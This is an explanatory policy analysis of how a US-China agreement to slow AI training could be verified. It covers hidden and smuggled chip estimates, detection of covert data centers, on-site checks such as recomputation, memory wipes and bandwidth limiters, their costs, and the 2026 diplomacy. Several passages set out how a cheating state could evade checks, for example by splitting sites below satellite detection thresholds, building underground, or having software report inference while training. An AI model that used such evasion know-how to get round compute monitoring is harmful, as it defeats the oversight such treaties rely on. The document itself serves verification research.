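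A cheating state benefits when its rival underestimates how many chips it has. If the state owns a million chips and its rival estimates 850,000, it can declare 850,000 and hide the other 150,000 without contradicting the estimate. This 15% error leaves room for three times as many hidden chips as the 5% Clymer assumes, and because 15% is the median error, half of all errors are larger. Clymer's figure is reasonable only if chips are easier to count than weapons.

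### What researchers have counted so far

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use public data from Epoch AI to see how much is already known about where AI chips are and who owns them. Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

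Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, using permits, company documents and satellite images, so its results don't mean that 85% of chips are hidden. Intelligence agencies could presumably find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. But ownership records don't show which building a chip is in.

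The "chips" in these figures are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares each chip's peak speed with that of an H100, so one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. China has many more physical chips than H100-equivalents. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that it had 4.6 million at the end of 2025. If both estimates cover the same chips, the average chip in China has about a quarter of an H100's capacity.

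Five percent of 1.12 million H100-equivalents is 56,000. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 10 megawatts (MW) per 10,000 H100-equivalents, so these would need 56 MW. A state could divide them among six sites of just over 9 MW each, all below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection may start to fail.

The power estimate is probably too low. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives over 10 GW for the 15 million. If that covers only the chips, as Epoch AI's power figures usually do, then doubling it for cooling and other equipment also gives about 1.3 kW each. At that rate, the 56,000 would need 73 MW and eight sites. The state would need more power and more sites if it hid older chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

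### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's estimate that China has 1.12 million H100-equivalents leaves out chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would bring China's total to about 1.78 million, more than a third of it smuggled.

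The estimate combines two methods. One starts from chips that disappeared on the way to legitimate buyers, according to indictments and news reports. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. In another case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by how much each seems to sell. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

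Most of the allegations remain unproven, and nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of all smuggling. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling is extensive. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

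A treaty inspector might still find smuggled chips, since many may be in ordinary commercial data centers, which satellites can see and China could declare. But the manufacturer's records show the chips as sold to someone else, so China could leave them out of its declaration with less risk of being caught.

Smuggling casts doubt on the most optimistic estimate, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group wrote Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, partly by using the customer records of Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC to trace chips to their final locations. For a smuggled chip, those records end at a front company. Even if the estimate is right, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the world's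 20.2 million chips. If all of those were in China, they would be 17% of its stock.

The group also estimated how much computing China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, if China began a year before the deal. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a range of 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, with 80% confidence. Applied to today's stock, that is roughly 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes Clymer's 56,000. According to the post, team members had different intuitions and substantial uncertainty remains.

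### Finding old chips and following new ones

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, and the parties could halt production if this tracking failed. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

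Once this tracking works, the stock of hidden chips can hardly grow, so the verifier mainly has to find chips that were hidden before the agreement began. A state that expects an agreement can therefore gain an advantage by hiding chips early. For the same reason, governments would gain from tracking chips before they have agreed on anything else.

| Method | Chips that exist at the start | Chips made later | Main weakness |
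|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Yes | Yes | Middlemen and smuggling |
| Tracking from the factory | No | Yes | Theft on the way, or a secret factory |
| Satellite and aerial images | Large sites | Large sites | Small or underground sites |
| Electricity records | Large sites | Large sites | Private generators and similar customers |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Yes | Yes | Small, loyal staffs |
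| Challenge inspections | Yes | Yes | Inspectors must know where to look |

Data centers are identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. With 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container.

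The 10 MW limit comes from a single study, in which Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, but those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the study doesn't show whether it can find sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. If satellites could find everything above 4 MW, hiding 73 MW would take 19 sites instead of eight.

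Electricity records could help find hidden data centers, which draw nearly constant power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A state could also keep a data center out of electricity records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

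A state might hide undeclared AI chips in some of the halls of a known data center. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 633 large and very large data centers in China in 2023. A satellite can show that one of them exists, but not that it contains such chips.

The state could also build where satellites can't see. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100-equivalents could operate underwater, but that the cost would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than anything else. A data center in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its owner could pass off the construction as ordinary digging. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

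People who build the sites, repair the machines or supply the parts may notice data centers that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' records, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. Scher and Thiergart think that within a year governments could use spies, interviews and whistleblowers to look for hidden sites. But a smaller site employs fewer people who might talk.

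A challenge inspection is a visit, usually at short notice, to a place that the other state has not declared. Suppose analysts list 1,000 suspicious buildings, eight of which contain hidden chips, and inspectors visit 100 of the buildings at random. Each hidden site has a one-in-ten chance of a visit, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. Dividing the chips among more sites makes each site harder to notice, but it gives inspectors more chances to find one, which is enough to expose the violation.

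Governments may not allow that many visits. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators argued over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. War on the Rocks, a security magazine, describes both sides' numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical findings. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

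AI Frontiers compares hiding a training run from inspectors to taking off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison seems right for a data center the size of a small town, but less apt for eight ordinary-looking buildings.

### Why the search would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how each part of enforcement would fare as a forbidden model takes less computing to train. Inspectors at a declared site check every chip, so inspection works whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. Tracking new chips also still works, because the factories remain few and large. A secret factory might one day become practical, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the hidden data center it supplied.

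The search for existing chips has no such advantage. As hidden sites shrink, their cooling, power use and staff look more like those of ordinary buildings, and the number of buildings to search grows. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses no more power than a mid-sized business, and there are millions of businesses that size.

However, the ranking understates how hard declared sites are to check, because it counts shutting them down as a solution. If the treaty lets declared chips keep serving customers, the taps, recomputation and memory tests could fail before the search for hidden chips does. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards. If developers learned to train strong models on those, inspectors would have far more chips to find.

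### When hidden chips are enough by themselves

Even a small hidden stock of chips can help a cheater who combines it with declared chips. To train a model on hidden chips alone, the cheater needs enough of them to finish in a reasonable time. The table shows how many hidden chips could finish a training run in 90 days if each averages 30% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

| Size of the run (operations) | H100-equivalents needed | Power at 1.3 kilowatts each |
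|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 430 | 0.6 MW |
| 10^25 | 4,300 | 6 MW |
| 10^26 | 43,000 | 56 MW |
| 10^27 | 430,000 | 560 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements with a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest limit, which 430 hidden chips could exceed in three months. No search could reliably find so few chips. But a training run of that size would only produce a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is already public, so the violation would change little.

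A state might need 10^27 operations to train a model from scratch that overtakes today's best, which is the figure Lucid Computing uses for a frontier run. The 56,000 hidden chips would take almost two years to do this. All 660,000 smuggled chips could do it in about two months, but they would need about 860 MW, spread over nearly 90 sites if each stayed below 10 MW. So hiding 5% would probably not be enough to train a new frontier model today, but hiding most of the smuggled chips would be.

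Improving a model that the state already has takes much less computing. In 90 days, 56,000 chips could perform more than a thousand times the 10^23 operations that the draft treaty allows for such improvements, or several hundred times if reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much that much computing would improve a frontier model.

The risk from hidden chips also grows over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given model every year. After three years, a model that takes 430,000 chips today would take about 54,000, and the hidden 5% could train it in 90 days without adding any chips. Better hardware should matter less. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of performance per watt increasing about 1.6 times each year, but a hidden site benefits only if new chips reach it, which tracking from the factory is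 meant to prevent.

The AI Futures Project treats new algorithms as a greater danger than new chips because algorithms spread to secret projects and chips do not, according to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. Plan A would let declared computing grow and heavily restrict research into better algorithms. That would keep a secret project small by comparison, but governments would have to enforce limits on ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips.

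## What can be installed quickly, and what must exist first

If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to stop training new models, no limiters, taps or memory tests would be ready to install, so the two countries would have to begin with measures that need no new equipment. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Technical checks would then let the data centers restart. He calls himself a non-expert, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows the same logic.

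### Switching off what nobody can check

Under the draft treaty, owners would gather their chips in monitored sites and power down any whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Inspectors would keep checking that the powered-down chips stayed off. Once the chips are together, the operator can cut power to a whole site from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements on AI. Seven would post inspectors at data centers and five would restrict the connections between chips, but only the draft treaty would gather the chips in monitored sites.

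This puts the burden of proof on the owner, which makes sense to anyone who fears superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do. If inspectors shut down a data center that isn't training a new model, its customers lose a service for a while, but if they leave one running that is, its owner may finish a model that nobody can withdraw. A government that considers catastrophe unlikely will weigh the two mistakes differently, because the loss of service is certain.

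Part of the shutdown would hardly affect customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a different proposal with an imaginary company that uses 66% of its computing for research into more capable models. If real companies are similar, a ban on training would leave many of their chips with little permitted work. The owners could power those chips down immediately, but deciding what to do with the chips that serve customers would be harder.

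How much service customers lose depends on how long the checks take to install. Suppose the chips that serve customers stay off until engineers have equipped their site, and engineers equip sites at a steady rate. If equipping all the sites takes a year, customers lose half a year's worth of service. If the devices are already in a warehouse and installation takes three months, they lose about six and a half weeks' worth. David thinks that having the tools closer to ready would make a treaty more likely as well as reduce the loss of service.

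Unplugging the fast cables between racks would be a milder first step. In late 2025 Google had enough chips to fill about 30,000 racks. If two technicians needed an hour for each rack, 100 pairs working day and night would finish in under two weeks. Ordinary training software would become extremely slow, and so would any service whose model is too large for one rack. The measure would work best against a state that hadn't anticipated it, because one that had already developed training methods with little communication could keep training. Inspectors or cameras would have to make sure that nobody plugged the cables back in.

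Gathering the chips would take longer. The draft treaty gives owners 120 days, so only the large, known data centers could be monitored in the first weeks.

### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need new devices. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing, but couldn't change anything. The article claims that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every job on their chips, so access might require little more than a set of passwords. AI programs could search the records for suspicious activity, and inspectors could then question the people involved.

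These inspectors could enforce rules that no device on a cable can. They could ask what the largest jobs are for, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or allow a company to train a model for safety but not for greater skill at coding. They might also notice a company using its permitted model to invent better training algorithms. That work would pass a memory test and a recomputation check because it is genuine inference.

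The drawback is that each side would see the other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal most of these by bribing employees or hacking computers. But stealing takes time and may yield only part of what a rival wants, while an inspector with access to the code could get all of it in the first week. The side that is ahead has more to lose, so it would agree only if it believed that it was already losing its lead or that the pause was worth more than the lead.

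AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand for more than two decades. Counting works well for physical objects, but a training run is a program, and an inspector sees it mostly through records that the company's own software produces. A government that wanted to cheat could have that software report inference while the chips trained. Keeping the false records consistent across thousands of machines and many employees for months would be hard with foreign inspectors in the building, but it is unknown how hard. AI Frontiers cites no trial in which inspectors looked for a run that a skilled team was hiding.

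Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and to publish the share of their computing that goes to research on more capable models. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that basic logging and reporting would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. That is close to the 5% that Clymer would leave unexplained on declared chips. However, the logging runs on the companies' own machines, so it fails Clymer's condition that hardware enforce the check.

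Inspectors are still the best stopgap, because they could start within weeks and could watch engineers install the devices that would later do some of the inspectors' work. AI Frontiers expects the two countries to develop better technical checks in the meantime.

### What a year would allow

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer asked which methods engineers could install securely with one year of lead time. The table lists his answers alongside the tests researchers had published or started by late 2026.

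| Method | Clymer's answer | Tests by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging links between racks | Yes | Ordinary technicians' work |
| Bandwidth limiters | Yes, down to 100 KB/s | Traffic alarms on four chips, and a limiter prototype |
| Recomputing outputs | Probably, but covert channels might stay above 1% | Exact repetition on rented chips, and a pilot on one rack |
| Memory wipes | Maybe impractical | A small prototype, and an estimate of 43 minutes per wipe |
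| Proof of work or memory | Probably practical, with many snags | Timed questions and puzzles on single chips |

The two methods that got a plain "yes" only restrict communication, and Clymer thought training would hardly slow if governments relied on them. Whether rapid checks could work therefore depended on the other three methods. After about a week of research, he called this an open question because he knew of no demonstration that met any of his thresholds.

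In a later edit, he reversed this judgment and said that developing the measures on short notice is feasible, and that proof of memory and recomputation are the most likely to work. He attributes the change to more thought and conversations, and cites no new experiment. The edit is undated, but the post's figures for Google's chips date from late 2025, so he wrote the post no earlier than that.

Clymer's forecast of prototypes within a few months has held up fairly well. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses the method of Karvonen and colleagues, which tolerates small rounding differences, so by itself it probably won't reach the 0.01% threshold. Amodo Design has also built and timed a memory wipe. Clymer said he would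 consider the question settled once a test met a threshold on a rack that was serving customers, but none of the tests in the table did.

The three methods together are more promising than any one alone, since Clymer thinks that reaching just one of the thresholds would be enough against current algorithms. If each method had an even chance of being ready in a year, and the chances were independent, there would be about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one was ready. The chances aren't fully independent, because recomputation and memory wipes both need a tight traffic cap and a pod with no hidden connections, so both would fail if engineers couldn't secure the pods.

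Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, worries that researchers may focus too much on checking that data centers run only inference. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by confirming that a run stays below an agreed number of operations. She thinks this is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. Countries that had prepared only inference checks could agree to little except a complete halt to training, or small training runs watched by inspectors. Lui doesn't want work on inference checks to stop, and she cites the scenario *AI 2040*, which recommends developing them first and ways to verify training afterward.

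### Options that take several years

Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on data center computation after a few years of serious effort. Their estimate is longer than Clymer's, partly because they want to verify detailed rules even when a state is trying to cheat, while Clymer wants only enough checking to slow training by about a year.

A proposal from October 2026 would take longer still. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the more than two dozen researchers behind it, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train models and make "inference-only" chips instead, for a pause of perhaps ten years. These chips would restrict the operations that training needs, and could also block any model that hasn't passed certain tests.

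With chips like these, a verifier would no longer have to infer from traffic or memory whether a machine was training. But millions of training-capable chips are already in use, and governments would have to switch them off, watch them or wait for them to become obsolete. An agreement would therefore need the quicker checks during the transition. Rival states would also have to trust that the factories built the restriction into every chip.

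### What has to be ready before anyone signs

Clymer's one-year estimate assumes that people start work when the year begins. The table lists what they would need and how developed each item was by late 2026.

| Needed beforehand | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Devices that hostile experts have tried to break | One testbed at work; physical security "not on track" in Amodo's progress report |
| Factories to make them | Prototypes only |
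| A list of chips and site layouts | Public data locate 15% of the world's frontier AI chips |
| Serving software that permits exact recomputation | Available for some models, mostly tested on Nvidia chips |
| Inspection rights | None between the two countries |
| Trained inspectors | Small testing institutes, but no inspectorate |
| A procedure for disputes | Ideas in research papers |

Attempts to break the devices probably need to start earliest, because nobody can predict when a flaw will be found. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded "red team", a group of experts paid to attack the system, decides how to test it and publishes the results even when a method fails. The published failures will be especially useful to a government deciding whether to trust the equipment. *The People Building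 a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes those working on the technology as a small group of engineers, so hiring more people might speed up the work considerably.

Manufacturing has had much less attention than design. The world has about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. At 100 per rack, limiting every rack would take about 200,000 devices, or 400,000 if each government put its own on the same cable. Older racks hold fewer H100-equivalents each, which would raise the number. To make 400,000 in a year, factories would have to make about 1,100 a day. Electronics companies routinely make far more network cards than that, but these devices would need components that both sides could inspect, and spares for random examination.

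Memory tests depend on an inventory of chips, which owners could begin now at little expense. Companies presumably have most of the records already, though not in a form that a foreign inspector could check. Each government could require its own companies to prepare this list and keep it secret until an agreement was signed. The list could still leave out smuggled chips, and tighter export rules could make smuggling more tempting.

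The serving software is closer to ready, since operators can fix the order of additions or log their batch sizes. The bigger gap is that Cankaya's work on exact repetition covers only Nvidia hardware. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own range of chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). A treaty check would also need the same work on Huawei's chips, which requires access to them and probably Chinese engineers.

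Neither the United States nor China has anyone trained for inspections on this scale. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Each site would need about ten people to keep one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours, or roughly 3,000 to 13,000 inspectors in total, although not all of these sites hold AI chips. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, gives the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI as $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. At $150,000 a person, the entire American budget would pay for 100 inspectors.

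China has broader powers over its companies, but Delo describes oversight as scattered among the internet regulator, the industry ministry and several other agencies. Many of the best technical experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms. No Chinese rule gives independent evaluators a continuing place inside a company while it develops a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed such evaluators, but American law doesn't require them either.

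The two governments can't sensibly agree on a procedure for disputes until someone has run the equipment on an honest data center for months and counted the false alarms. This is another reason to start trials before an agreement, so that the governments aren't still learning what a normal fault looks like in the first weeks of a treaty.

### What the checks may cost

For a data center like xAI's Colossus 1, Cankaya's ceiling of 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware would be about $930 million, and the ideal ceiling of 1% would be about $93 million.

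His estimates for individual parts add up to less than the higher ceiling. Taps at the edge of a 200,000-chip data center would cost under $1 million. Storing a year of text would cost around €45 million, assuming double the estimate for 100,000 chips. Optical taps that sample traffic between the racks would add 0.2 to 1.5%, or about $19 million to $140 million. Together these come to roughly 0.7 to 2% of the data center's cost, not counting shielding, guards and the sealed room for recomputation.

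Lost computing time could cost more than all the equipment. A memory wipe every eight hours would take 9% of an operator's computing time, equivalent to losing 9% of the hardware, and would nearly use up the higher allowance by itself. Operators would then have good reason to prefer recomputation, if it could be made exact enough.

How much capacity an owner will give up for a check also depends on the alternative. While no agreement exists, a company gains little from a check and may refuse to give up even 1%. Under a treaty that requires every unverified chip to be switched off, the same company would be better off losing 20% of its capacity to a check than losing all of it. Cankaya's percentages therefore matter most for getting devices installed early, while companies can still refuse.

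### The diplomacy of 2026

The governments had agreed on almost none of these preparations by early December 2026. Their talks on AI began with a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the planned discussion of AI safety as one of the summit's most important results. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

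President Trump wasn't offering a slowdown. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He believed the United States led China by at least a year and said he didn't want to open up its AI work. When asked about American calls to slow down, China's foreign ministry criticized "threat narratives". Zhao reads this as a response to how Americans had framed the issue, not as a position on slowing AI.

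The November meeting in Shenzhen went slightly further. Beforehand, Bessent said the dialogue should include exchanging methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward, he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a Chinese account in which Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start.

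None of the announced terms covers what data centers do with their chips. An incident channel could one day be used for complaints about failed checks, but there may be little to report through it now because, as Delo points out, no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government.

American and Chinese researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other scholars, divides verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The scholars say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the methods in a way that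 both trust.

Joint research may be the easiest place for the governments to begin, because it commits neither of them to a pause. The two sides also need to test devices together, since a device that only Americans have tried to break will not reassure China. Amodo cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could use a single server rack in each country, running an openly published model so that neither side had to reveal secrets.

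Others have proposed ways to reach an agreement on slowing AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two presidents to use their September meeting to gain time for research on controlling AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, a freeze that preserved the American lead would fail however good the checks were. The paper recommends that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to push China toward a mutual deal, but China might see the threat as proof that the proposal was about winning the race and become less willing to admit inspectors.

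No government appears to have endorsed any of these checks for use in an agreement. The clearest sign of public money is the red team at Lucid's testbed, though Amodo doesn't name the government paying for it. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Amodo wrote afterward that engineers still needed governments and companies to tell them which claims mattered most. Until someone decides what a device must prove, it will be hard to finish one within a year.

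The US government has asked its own companies for something narrower. Six companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These commitments concern the safety of the companies' models. An auditor could learn a great deal about how a company uses its chips, but the reported terms don't require that.

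Outsiders can do little today to check an AI company's claim that it has paused training. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The public and OpenAI's competitors had to take its word that the run had stopped. A company that wanted to prove such a pause could power down the training cluster in front of an outside inspector, or let engineers attach taps and limiters to it for a few weeks. The requirements would be much lower than for a check between rival states, and the engineers would get their first trial of the equipment in a frontier data center whose owner wants the check to succeed.
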